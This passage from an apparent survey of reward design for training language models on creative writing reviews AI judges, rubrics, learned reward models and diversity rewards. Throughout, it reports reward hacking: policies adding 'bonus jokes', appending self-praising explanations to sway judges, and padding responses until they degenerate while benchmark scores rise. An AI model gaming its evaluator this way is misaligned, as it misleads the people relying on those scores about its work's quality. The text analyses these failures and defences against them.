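*Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, an informal experiment posted on LessWrong, is a clear example of a policy learning a judge's preferences. It used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to write jokes, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. At first GPT-4.1 rated how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and Qwen learned to repeat classic jokes.

The experimenters then wrote a more detailed rubric that also rewarded originality. Qwen soon began to write absurdities and add little "bonus jokes" at the end. One joke had a tiny alien spaceship added to it. GPT-4.1 gave it 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality, which the experimenters thought was far too high.

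Next, the experimenters removed the separate score for originality and told the judge, GPT-4.1, to consider originality when rating humour. The reward rose steadily again, but two jokes tied for first place, and one of them was about a timeshare in hell. The experimenters worried that GPT-4.1 was just biased towards jokes about the devil cheating people, so they went back to an earlier checkpoint and restarted training. After a few more hours, Qwen was writing jokes that it described in its reasoning as absurd or oddly profound, although the experimenters had not requested either quality in any prompt.

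Each change to the rubric closed one loophole, and the policy found another. Only the experiment's creators and commenters read the jokes. The reward rose without making these readers laugh more, but the experiment doesn't show how most people would have rated the jokes. Commenters suggested averaging three judges' scores or giving known jokes a zero. One commenter changed the prompt to tell Claude that it would see both good and bad jokes and should be honest about each. Claude's rating of the final joke fell from 6 to 3, and it correctly described the joke as disjointed. But in another commenter's test, Claude noticed the same problem and still gave a 7.

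The comments also describe a reversed version that rewarded unfunny jokes. Phi-4-reasoning, a small model from Microsoft, produced a long string of garbled characters, then a paragraph explaining why this was one of the least funny jokes ever. The judge, o4-mini, gave it 10 out of 10 for unfunniness. The explanation may have influenced the judge as much as the joke did, so a developer should pass only the joke to the judge.

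### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Such problems have made some developers reluctant to use AI judges in training. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) reports that DeepSeek cited reward hacking as its reason for not using them to train R1. Moonshot AI did use one to train its model Kimi K2, and added rules to limit reward hacking.

For creative writing and other tasks without a checkable answer, K2 writes several responses and then compares them in pairs. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), it judges them using three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics describe the assistant's general values, prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, and people write further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. In a summary by DigitalOcean, a cloud company, the core values include clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity, and the prescriptive rules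 forbid opening praise and justifications. Both rules seem to target sentences that could improve a response's chances in the comparison without improving the answer, such as the explanation attached to the garbled joke.

Moonshot also trains the critic during the run, using K2's latest answers to problems that a program can check. This should help the critic keep up as the policy changes, which a fixed reward model can't do. Moonshot argues that learning to judge these answers also improves the critic's judgement on subjective tasks. That is plausible for factual accuracy and instruction following, but it is hard to see how checking a mathematical proof would help a critic recognise an overused metaphor. Since the policy and the critic are the same model, they are likely to have similar preferences.

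K2's training also sets a maximum length for each type of task and penalizes answers that exceed it, because reinforcement learning often makes answers longer. For creative writing, the sampling temperature starts high and falls during training, so that K2 generates more varied texts early on. The report credits the whole process with improving creative writing, but it lists no creative writing benchmarks, and the contribution of the rubrics remains unknown.

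### Rubrics for each request and rubrics for weak judges

POLARIS used one rubric for every story, and that rubric would be a poor fit for a wedding speech or an advertising slogan. In *UniCreative* (2026), a critic model works out the genre and length of each request, then writes five criteria for it. These might cover foreshadowing and character growth for a novel, or brevity and visual impact for a slogan. *Writer-R1* (2026) also creates a rubric for each request and has the judge score the response item by item. Writing a rubric for each request makes the criteria more relevant, but it adds another model that can make mistakes, and scores are no longer comparable across requests. The lack of comparable scores is tolerable with GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt.

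*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses this property. An expert judge is too expensive to score every story, so a language model writes a rubric that helps a cheaper judge agree with the expert. The model is told that the two judges need to agree only on each story's advantage. Such a rubric is easier to test than a list of literary virtues, because a developer can compare the cheaper judge's rankings with the expert's before training starts. But the policy will learn any bad taste the expert has.

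The rubric can also contain a mistake, or a criterion that someone has planted. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) tests a defence on creative writing tasks with deliberately corrupted rubrics. The model writes a response, criticises it against the rubric, and then rewrites the rubric for later use. The flaw should be easier to see once the model has followed it. The procedure runs while the model is in use and doesn't change its weights, but a developer could also apply it to a rubric before training on that rubric.

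A better judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that, on medical and scientific tasks, weak judges gave credit for partly meeting a criterion or for points the answer only implied. Stronger judges made far fewer of these errors, but the rubric still left out some important kinds of failure. Judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the original model when they didn't.

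A developer of a style reward can run the same check by asking readers which of two stories they prefer, without giving them any criteria. The POLARIS annotators gave each text an overall rating, but also filled in a rubric with headings such as voice, atmosphere and showing versus telling, which overlap with the merits used in training. Reading with those headings in mind may have made them favour POLARIS-9B more than ordinary readers would.

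## Training on learned preferences

A reward model trained on people's choices can pick up qualities that a rubric misses because nobody thought to write them down, along with anything else that influenced the choices. How well the training works depends on where the preference pairs come from, what form the reward takes, and how the developer handles requirements that the choices don't cover, such as a word limit.

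### Edits as preference pairs

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) derived preferences from edits. They paired each of 1,282 machine-written paragraphs with a version that a trained writer had improved, typically with about eight edits, and treated the edited version as the preferred one. Each version also has a quality score from 1 to 10. Both versions have much the same content, so the pair isolates the quality of the writing better than two unrelated stories could. A reader who chooses between two machine-written paragraphs may dislike both, and the paragraphs may differ in so many ways that the choice reveals little.

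The researchers used 1,000 of these pairs to train ModernBERT-Large, a small model that reads text but doesn't generate it, to predict a paragraph's score and to pick the better of two. They then tested it on five sets of pairs and compared it with Pangram, the AI-text detector, counting whichever text Pangram rated less machine-like as its pick. The table shows how often each model's picks matched the recorded preferences.

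| Test set | Texts compared | Reward model | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | Long stories, human and AI | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| Held-out edits | AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Human and human | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | AI and AI, judged by public votes | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Average | | 74.3% | 65.0% |

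The reward model's average of 74.3% falls to 68% without Synthetic Mirror. Pangram got every pair in that set right, so the human text must always be the preferred one there, and a scorer could do equally well just by recognising machine prose. The reward model does no better than chance on public votes, which is unsurprising given how differently experts and general readers judge the same prose. Its 67.3% on Style Mimic is the most encouraging result, because both texts in those pairs are by people.

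The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 70B, a far larger model, on the same pairs. It reached only 57.6%, compared with 70.2% when they added explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the training data and 67.3% when they trained Llama to write such explanations itself. Explanations helped Llama, but the small model did better without them.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used this reward to choose among rewrites rather than to train a policy. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama to find weak phrases in a draft, rewrite them and insert the new versions. For each of 100 drafts, the fine-tuned model wrote 20 rewrites and the reward model picked the best. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random rewrite and the chosen rewrite, with three writers judging each set. The average ranks, with 1 the best, were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random rewrite and 1.58 for the chosen one, so most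 of the improvement came from selection rather than rewriting.

The writers agreed with the reward model's preference 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than a point. A single writer agreed 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% when they differed by more than three points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, 80% agreement corresponds to a difference of 1.4 points, so one point from this model equals less than half a Bradley-Terry point. A developer who used the raw scores as a reward would need to at least double beta to avoid exaggerating these writers' preferences.

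The judges were people, so they couldn't share a language model's blind spots. But they and the writers whose edits had trained the model all came from MFA programmes, so the result shows agreement only within one literary culture. Choosing among 20 rewrites is also a much less severe test of a scorer than training a policy on it.

A later version of the reward model shows how easily reputation can get into a reward. The researchers added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 paragraphs that MFA students had published in literary magazines, each scored 7.5. These scores reflect who wrote the paragraphs or where they appeared, not what a reader thought of them. The new reward model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models working from short prompts 4.8 to 6.6. That ranking is plausible, but a policy trained on such a reward might learn those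 five authors' surface habits.

### A reward model that explains its choice

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes Reinforcement Learning for Creative Storytelling (RLCS), a method that trains a generative reward model and then uses it to train a policy. The policy receives character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of the next events, and writes the next part of the story. The reward model analyses the coherence, originality and emotional effect of two continuations and picks one.

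Its training had two stages. Professional screenwriters had judged over 4,000 pairs without recording their reasons, so in the first stage the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis and a verdict for each pair. Gemini judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers kept only the roughly 1,400 pairs where it picked the screenwriters' favourite both times. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B by SFT to reproduce the analyses and verdicts. Filtering the pairs ensures that each analysis reaches the screenwriters' verdict, but the screenwriters may have had quite different reasons.

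The second stage used the pairs on which Gemini had failed, plus new pairs on which several language models agreed in both presentation orders. The reward model itself was the policy in GRPO. It wrote several analyses of the same pair, and each earned +1 if its verdict was right and −1 if it was wrong. The reward did not depend on whether the analysis made sense. Agreement with screenwriters on 500 test pairs rose from 63.1% after the first stage to 68.3% after the second. On the same test, Gemini reached 60%, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 62%, and a scalar reward model the same size as Li and colleagues' model reached 54.1%.

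The paper's appendix describes the training preferences differently, as annotations by models such as Gemini and Claude, so it is unclear how much of the reward was learned from screenwriters' preferences. If most of it was learned from Gemini and Claude, it would be surprising that the reward model agreed with screenwriters more often than either of them did.

During training, Li and colleagues weighted the rewards by the model's confidence, a technique they call entropy-based reward shaping. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one. An output with entropy above the batch's median counts as unsure. After weighting, the rewards are:

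| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong verdict | −1.5 | −1.0 |

The aim is to correct confident mistakes and reinforce lucky successes, while training less on what the model already knows. But the formula can also make the model less likely to be confidently right. If all the verdicts in a group are right, half of them confident and half unsure, their average reward is +1. The advantage is the reward minus this average, so the confident verdicts get an advantage of −0.5 and the unsure ones +0.5. In a group where every verdict is wrong, the unsure ones also get a positive advantage.

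Without the weights, neither group would provide any training signal, so the shaping creates a general incentive to be unsure. The 32-billion-parameter model's entropy did rise steadily during training. Li and colleagues interpret this as healthy exploration, which may be partly right. They also report that training was less stable without the weights and that people preferred the full method's stories 58.9% of the time.

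### What 68% agreement provides

Li and colleagues turn pairwise verdicts into rewards for the story policy by picking one story at random from each group as a reference and comparing the others with it. A story gets +1 if the reward model prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. A perfect judge would always give +1 to a story that is better than the reference. A judge that is right 68.3% of the time gives such a story 0.683 − 0.317, or about +0.37, on average. With the scalar model's accuracy of 54.1%, the average would be +0.08.

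A weak signal can still train a policy if the judge's errors are random, but it takes more comparisons. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the judge's accuracy above 50%. A judge with 54.1% accuracy therefore needs about 20 times as many comparisons as one with 68.3%, which in turn needs seven or eight times as many as a perfect judge.

The accuracy during training is also probably below 68%, because the researchers built the test pairs to differ in dialogue, pacing or plot, whereas two stories by the same policy for the same outline may differ very little. The room for improvement depends on how often two screenwriters would agree with each other, and even expert readers of fiction often disagree.

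Despite this, the trained policy did well when human annotators compared its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts. The policy started as a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training on stories, including SFT on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels.

| RLCS compared with | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model after SFT only | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
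| GRPO with the scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The win over Gemini is notable because the reward model learned from reasoning that Gemini supplied. The win may come partly from the policy's training on this exact kind of task, with excerpts from novels as examples.

### A more accurate reward that trained a worse policy

In RLCS, the reward model that agreed with people more often also produced the better policy. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. Working mostly in Chinese, it compared a scalar reward model trained on 200,000 preference pairs with a pairwise generative one trained on about 10,000 of the clearest writing pairs. The generative model writes criteria for the request, critiques both texts, and scores each from 0 to 10.

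Their training method, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization, also picks a random reference from each group. Suppose it picks opening D in the earlier ferry example, where A scored 2, B 7, C 6 and D 5. B and C both get +1 and A gets −1, so B gets no extra reward for beating D by more than C does. The method uses the +1 or −1 directly as the advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation. The researchers discard a group if its reference beats or loses to nearly everything else in it.

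They trained Qwen3-32B-Base with each reward, without SFT first:

| | Scalar reward | Pairwise reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Reward model's accuracy on everyday messages | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| Policy's score on the in-house test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Policy's score on WritingBench (out of 10) | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Average length of a response | 1,872 | 1,292 |
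| Average length of unnecessary explanation | 417 | 58 |

The scalar reward model was seven to eight percentage points more accurate, but the policy trained on it learned to add long explanations of how well the answer met the request. These took up 22% of its average response, compared with 4% for the other policy. Some of its responses degenerated into largely unreadable text. Despite these faults, it had the highest WritingBench score of any model in the comparison, above DeepSeek-R1's 8.55, so a developer relying on that benchmark alone would have chosen it.

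An accuracy test can miss such a weakness because it will include few texts that are gibberish or one-fifth self-praise.

The failure was much less severe when training started from an SFT model. The scalar policy then scored 3.69 on the in-house test and the pairwise policy scored 3.93. Human evaluators compared the two on 166 prompts and found the pairwise policy better on 28, worse on 18 and about the same on 120. If the policies were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 nearly one time in five. Evaluators preferred the pairwise policy to its starting model more clearly, by 47 to 13 with 106 ties.

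Jia and colleagues scored the in-house test with a separate scalar reward model trained on human annotations for the test's own prompts. They report that its scores agreed well with human judgments. It is the same kind of model as the reward that failed, so it could also favor long responses, yet its scores for the padded policy were lower. This makes the collapse credible, and the unreadable responses would be hard to dispute in any case. The advantage of pairwise rewards on top of SFT is less certain.

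### Scalar and pairwise rewards compared

Lei and colleagues provide another comparison, using an AI judge, Qwen-Plus, instead of a trained reward model. The judge either rated each response on its own or compared it with a reference text.

| | Result for pairwise reward | Who judged | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, no SFT | 3.84, against 2.83 for scalar | A reward model | Training data, written reasoning and optimiser |
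| Jia and colleagues, after SFT | 28 wins, 18 losses, 120 ties | People | The same |
| Li and colleagues | Preferred 62.7% of the time | People | Written reasoning, and higher accuracy |
| Lei and colleagues | 86.98, against 84.50 for single ratings | WritingBench | Access to a reference text |

All four results favour pairwise rewards, but none of the experiments changed only the form of the reward. In Li and colleagues' comparison, which kept the optimiser and confidence weights the same, the pairwise model was also 14 percentage points more accurate. In Lei and colleagues', the judge might have benefited just from seeing a good answer. On LitBench, a scalar model was as accurate as a generative one, so scalar scores are not inherently worse at predicting taste.

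Pairwise rewards may resist exploitation because a text can receive at most +1. Under a scalar reward, a text gets a larger advantage the more it outscores its group, but under a pairwise reward it gains nothing further once it has won. A bias could still spread, because a slightly more padded text would keep winning if the judge favored padding. The cap is a more likely explanation than the one sometimes given, that each text competes with others by the same policy. That competition can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO also subtracts the group's average, so a habit shared by every text gives none of them an advantage under either reward. No experiment has isolated these effects.

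Lei and colleagues also found that the choice of reference matters. When every response had to beat the best of several strong models' answers, the policy's WritingBench score fell from 83.71 to 82.51, because the policy won so rarely that it had few successes to learn from. They instead ranked the references for each prompt from worst to best. The policy starts against the weakest, which is comparable to its own early work, and moves on to the next when it wins. This schedule raised the average over three benchmarks to 84.49, from 83.41 without one.

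The judges for these benchmarks differed from the training judge, Qwen-Plus, and replacing Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3 gave nearly the same average score. However, WritingBench is not fully independent of the training, because the judge model that Wu and colleagues built for it also selected the training prompts and ranked the references. In a small check on 100 prompts, people preferred the trained models to the best SFT models.

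### A constraint penalty that adapts to the group

None of these rewards guarantees that a text meets the formal requirements of a request. In *RLMR*, Liao and colleagues combine a scalar writing reward with a checker that passes or fails each text. The simple way to combine them is to put both on a scale from 0 to 1 and average them. This can fail when most of a group breaks the rules. Take four advertising slogans, of which only A stays within the word limit (the writing scores are invented):

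| | Within limit? | Writing score | Fixed average | Advantage | RLMR score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 5 | 0.75 | +1.49 | 5 | +1.66 |
| B | No | 9 | 0.45 | +0.34 | −12 | −0.10 |
| C | No | 3 | 0.15 | −0.82 | −18 | −0.73 |
| D | No | 2 | 0.10 | −1.01 | −19 | −0.83 |

With the fixed average, B loses half a point for being too long but still scores above the group's mean of 0.36, so training makes an unusable slogan more probable. A heavier fixed weight would solve the problem in this group, but it might outweigh differences in writing quality in another.

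RLMR instead calculates a new penalty, δ, for each group. The penalty has to put even the best rule-breaking text at least γ points below the group's mean after the deduction. If n texts have scores r, and k of them break the rules, this requires

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{n\, r_{\max}^{\text{vio}} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

where the first term contains the highest writing score among the rule-breakers. For the slogans, with γ at 1, δ is (36 + 4 − 19) / 1 = 21. This puts B at −12, one point below the new mean of −11. The researchers discard groups in which every text breaks the rules, because such groups lack the contrast between texts that training needs.

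The drawback of this guarantee is that when only one text in a group complies, it gets a large positive advantage however dull it is. If A's writing score were 1 instead of 5, its advantage would be almost the same. The policy learns to follow the rules from such groups, but it learns very little about how to write.

Liao and colleagues compared the rewards on Qwen2.5-32B. IFEval is a test of about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as including a keyword.

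| Reward | WritingBench (out of 10) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 83.36% |
| Writing only | 7.05 | 80.41% |
| Checker only | 5.73 | 82.77% |
| Fixed average | 7.13 | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 86.65% |
| RLMR without discarding uninformative groups | 7.34 | 87.14% |

Training on the writing reward alone led to the familiar pattern of reward hacking, in which the policy earned the highest writing rewards during training, but its responses grew to over 1,400 tokens and it followed instructions less well than before. RLMR improved both writing and instruction following. Its 3.3-point gain on IFEval is modest for a test of this size, but RLMR also beat the fixed average on IFEval by 2 to 5 points for three other models. Much of its lead on WritingBench came from discarding uninformative groups, a step that doesn't depend on the adaptive penalty.

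A program scored IFEval and Claude Sonnet 4 scored WritingBench, so neither judge closely resembled the writing reward, which Liao and colleagues had trained on human choices. Their human evaluations are harder to interpret. They report a 72.75% win rate in expert comparisons in the abstract of the version published in March 2026 at AAAI, an AI conference, but don't name the baseline. The figures in the body of the paper are lower. On 200 prompts, RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons with the writing-only policy and 33.5% of those with the fixed average, and the rest were ties or losses.

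The higher figure, 72.75%, may come from the first of these comparisons. RLMR would get exactly that score if it won 91 of the 200, tied the other 109, and each tie counted as half a win. But it seems unlikely that RLMR never lost. The 33.5% is more relevant to the adaptive penalty, though it is hard to interpret without the number of losses.

One of the paper's examples shows what the combined reward can miss. A doctor asks for a reply to a grateful patient's letter, with a prescribed opening and closing sentence. The writing-only policy left out the opening. RLMR's reply contains both sentences and received the best rating of the three methods compared. But it ends with a note to the doctor, in Chinese, that describes the reply as full of warmth and care. Jia and colleagues counted this kind of self-praise as reward hacking. The request did not forbid it, so a check of the doctor's requirements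 would not penalize it.

### A fixed penalty for the wrong approach

*UniCreative* uses fixed penalties to teach the policy when to plan, assuming that a long story needs a plan and that planning spoils a short poem or greeting. The reward model compares each text with a random one from its group, and the text gets +2 if it wins and −2 if it loses. Plans are left out of the comparison so that an impressive outline can't win it. The policy also loses 5 points if it plans a short text or fails to plan a long one, and up to 5 more if a text meant to be long is too short or one meant to be short is too long.

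The penalty for using the wrong approach outweighs the reward for quality. A text that wins its comparison with the wrong approach scores −3, lower than the −2 for a text that loses with the right one. The eight-billion-parameter policy's accuracy at deciding when to plan rose from 74.5% to 91.4%. Every training prompt came with a label for the right approach, so this gain is more accurately described as the result of direct training than as an emergent ability, which is how the paper presents it. The smallest policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 64.7% to 56.8% on the same decision, although its writing scores improved.

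The same eight-billion-parameter policy gained 5.3 points out of 100 on WritingBench, and its share of excellent greetings rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. AI judges scored the outputs in both evaluations. The greetings judge used the adversarial method of Wei and colleagues, and the reward model had trained on 6,000 examples from their greetings dataset. A policy that had learned the preferences in that dataset would score well on greetings whether or not recipients would like them.

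## Training on computed properties of text

A program can compute a reward by comparing a policy's text with an author's novels, with the chapter a novelist actually wrote next, or with the policy's other responses to the same prompt. This avoids most of the biases of annotators and AI judges, since no one has to rate the writing. But the comparisons measure resemblance, predictability or difference rather than quality, so the developer is relying on better writing to come with them.

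### Training towards an author

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, 2025) used a verifier as the reward to train four copies of an eight-billion-parameter model to write stories in the style of Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy.

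The verifier is a sentence-transformer, a network that turns a passage into a list of numbers so that a program can calculate how similar two passages are. The researchers tried four existing networks, which were poor at recognising authors. On average, they scored two passages by the same author only 0.05 to 0.07 higher than two passages by different authors. The researchers therefore fine-tuned them on 100,000 pairs of passages from 978 Project Gutenberg books. The passages in each pair came from different books on the same broad subject, such as adventure stories, which made it harder to recognise an author by topic.

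A pair of original passages got a label of 1 if the same author wrote both and 0 if not. But a policy that is only beginning to sound like Austen needs a score somewhere in between. To create intermediate labels, the researchers had GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, replace between 10% and 90% of the sentences in each passage. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares replaced in the two passages, the label is

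$$\left[(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)\right]^2$$

rounded to the nearest tenth. Two passages by the same author, each with 30% of its sentences replaced, get 0.7. Pairs by different authors supply the labels below 0.5, such as 0.3 when half the sentences in each passage are new. Among these altered pairs, more machine-written text always means a lower label, so the verifier may partly have learned to detect GPT-oss.

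The researchers chose the network that separated authors best after fine-tuning. On authors it had not seen in training, it gave 1,500-word passages an average similarity of 0.66 when they had the same author and 0.35 when they didn't. To make the results easier to interpret, the researchers calibrated the raw similarity, s:

$$S = \frac{s - a}{b - a}, \quad \text{limited to the range 0 to 1}$$

Here a is the 25th percentile for pairs by different authors and b is the 75th percentile for pairs by the same author. The paper's appendix gives these as about 0.23 and 0.82 for 1,500-word passages. With those values, the average pair by different authors scores 0.21 on the calibrated scale and the average pair by the same author scores 0.74. These scores are approximate because the paper's main text gives a wider gap between the two percentiles. A score of 1 means that a story resembles its reference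 passage at least as closely as three quarters of real same-author pairs resemble each other.

The training reward used the raw similarity and two other terms:

$$r = 0.6\, r_{\text{style}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{content}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{completeness}}$$

A small AI judge gave the content score for each story, from 0 to 0.9. It rated grammar, clarity, coherence and concision, and halved the score if the story wasn't about the requested plot. The KL penalty, with beta at 0.0005, barely constrained the policy.

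The table shows the average calibrated style scores on 200 test prompts per author. GPT-oss-120B scored highest of the four larger models that the researchers prompted for comparison.

| | Trained 8B model | GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Austen | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Twain | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Hardy | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Dickens | 0.81 | 0.37 |

The trained models averaged 0.893, but the verifier that scored this test had also supplied the reward and filtered the examples for the earlier SFT stage. The result therefore doesn't show that a reader, or even a different verifier, would rate the stories as more like Austen. The researchers kept *Pride and Prejudice* and *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* out of the verifier's training data, which guards against memorisation of those books. A policy could still exploit the verifier's other weaknesses, and the researchers acknowledge that the verifier may respond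 partly to vocabulary and subject matter.

An average of 0.893 is also higher than the 0.74 that real passages by one author typically score. The trained models may have learned to exaggerate each author's most recognisable habits. Scoring passages from *Emma* against *Pride and Prejudice* would have tested this. If those passages scored about 0.8, a policy scoring 0.98 would be exaggerating Austen's style.

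### What the completeness term checks

The completeness term gives a story full marks if it has between 1,200 and 1,600 words and its last line is "THE END". A story of that length could break off in the middle of a quarrel and still pass if it ended with that line. The content judge doesn't check for a resolution either, since its instructions are to ignore the quality of the plot.

The style term can also outweigh both of the others. Raising the raw similarity from 0.35 to 0.80 adds 0.27 to the reward, which is the most the content term can contribute. Liu, Bahja and colleagues report no scores for content or completeness, so it is unknown whether the stories got worse as their style scores rose. They warn that using the same 50 plots throughout may have encouraged repetitive structures, such as similar openings.

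The content term may even work against the style. Its judge rewards concise prose with clean grammar, but Dickens is seldom concise, and *Huckleberry Finn*, the reference for Twain, is full of deliberately nonstandard grammar. This conflict could explain Dickens's low score, as could the researchers' suggestion that his French phrases and Hardy's dialect are hard to reproduce. But Twain's high score shows that the conflict over grammar didn't stop the policy from satisfying the verifier.

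There is still no evidence that this reward improves on SFT alone for a developer who has an author's books. Readers have preferred the output of models fine-tuned on an author's works to imitations by trained writers, but no readers compared the stories in this experiment.

### Rewarding a plan that predicts the real chapter

A published novel can also provide a reward without serving as a model of style. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model to plan the next chapter of a book. The model receives an outline of the whole story, a summary of earlier chapters, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A second copy of the model, which training doesn't change, then writes the chapter.

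The reward depends on how much the plan helps that second copy to predict the real chapter. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. If x is the story material, a the plan and y the real chapter, the improvement is

$$I = \left[1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right] \times 100$$

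An improvement below 0.05% earns nothing. From there up to 1% the reward is 0.5, from 1% to 2% it is 0.9, and anything higher earns 1. Suppose that in the real next chapter of the ferry story, Marta asks a fisherman for help and he refuses. Without a plan, the chapter has a perplexity of 20. With four possible plans, the invented results are:

| Plan | Perplexity | Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
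| Marta feels sad about the ferry. | 20.04 | −0.2% | 0 |
| Marta looks for another boat. | 19.90 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Marta asks a fisherman, who refuses. | 19.70 | 1.5% | 0.9 |
| Marta steals a rowing boat and sinks it. | 20.10 | −0.5% | 0 |

Because an improvement of 1.5% applies to every token, it makes the real text of a 2,000-token chapter about 13 trillion times as probable.

The theft might have made a better chapter than the fisherman's refusal, but it gets no reward because the novelist didn't write it. Using this reward therefore assumes that plans that lead towards published chapters also lead to good ones, and its standard is only as high as the books in the training data. But the reward is hard to exploit with showy prose, because the policy can't see the real chapter and an ornate sentence in a plan helps only if it makes that chapter easier to predict.

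However, plans can be vague. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which builds on this method, gives the example "the chapter is interesting". It describes a reward that also uses another, randomly chosen chapter. If the reward favours plans that fit the real chapter better than the random one, it should discourage vague plans, which would fit both about equally well.

### Readers' preferences for the planned chapters

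Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in 2024 or later, which the models were unlikely to have seen in pretraining. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 1,004 chapters from 22 of the books. At the start of training, the model's plans made the real chapters very slightly harder to predict. On the four test books, plans from the trained model improved prediction by 0.6% for historical fiction and up to 1.7% for science fiction. Plans from the untrained model changed it by −0.3% and 0.7%, respectively.

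The researchers then asked people with jobs in creative writing to compare chapters written from different plans. The table shows the estimated probability that a reader prefers a chapter written from the trained policy's plan.

| | Compared with no plan | Compared with an untrained model's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.5% | 64.7% |
| Creativity | 81.2% | 70.6% |
| Language | 80.0% | 58.8% |
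| Development of characters and settings | 52.9% | 66.7% |
| Plot | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| Believable characters | 46.7% | 61.5% |

Rewarding planning made little difference to plot, even compared with using no plan, perhaps because every version of the model received the synopsis, which already outlined the plot. The gain in language is harder to explain, since the same copy of the model wrote the sentences in every case.

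These results come from only 20 comparisons for each pair of methods. The overall figures match 13 wins out of 17 and 11 out of 17, which suggests that three comparisons in each set were ties. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 about one time in twenty, and at least as uneven as 11 to 6 about one time in three. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the reward, so the evidence that training improved the chapters is encouraging but weak.

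A more direct test of the reward is whether readers prefer chapters whose plans scored well. Across 60 judgements, the correlation between improvement and preference was 0.33, close to Selene's 0.39 on narrativity, and no language model had to judge the stories. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, benefited less from training, and readers preferred its untrained version for creativity and language.

In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapter to any of the generated ones, so the researchers left it out of the comparisons. SFT did worst. Its chapters were so repetitive that the researchers cut the repeated passages before showing the chapters to readers. A thousand chapters may be too few for SFT on such a long task. With the likelihood reward, the policy learns more from the same books because it can try many plans for each chapter.

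### Adding variety to preference pairs

One remedy for the loss of variety in preference training is to give unusual texts more weight. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) does this in DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, and weights the training loss by the preferred text's scores for diversity, novelty, surprise and quality. The developer decides how much each score counts.

This definition covers more than variety, since psychologists expect creative work to be new, surprising and good as well as different. But surprise and novelty are easier to measure than quality, and a developer who gives them too much weight would train the model on the oddest texts that annotators would accept.

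*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a measure of diversity to choose which pairs of texts the model learns from. For example, a developer might take the most unusual of several good stories as the preferred text and the most typical of several poor ones as the rejected text. The training would then favour both quality and rarity. The method relies on accurate quality scores, because an unusual story that a scorer overrates could become the preferred text.

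The paper reports that the method worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both with a fixed set of pairs and with new pairs generated during training. The second case is the harder test because as an ordinary policy becomes less varied, so do the texts it is trained on, which narrows it further.

### Rewards for different words

GRPO already produces several texts for each prompt, so a program can compare them and reward those that differ from the rest. Unlike a fixed bonus, such as the half point for including a goblin, this reward shrinks as the other texts adopt the same feature.

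Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, tried two such rewards on translations of novels. The leave-one-out reward starts from the number of different pairs of neighbouring words in the group, divided by the total number of such pairs. It then compares this share with and without a given text:

$$R = 0.5 + 5\,\left[D(\text{group}) - D(\text{group without the text})\right], \quad \text{limited to the range 0 to 1}$$

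The other reward is one minus the text's average Self-BLEU, a measure of how many sequences of words it has in common with each of the others. Both treat variety as a matter of wording. Neither requires the words to make sense, as this group of openings to the ferry story shows:

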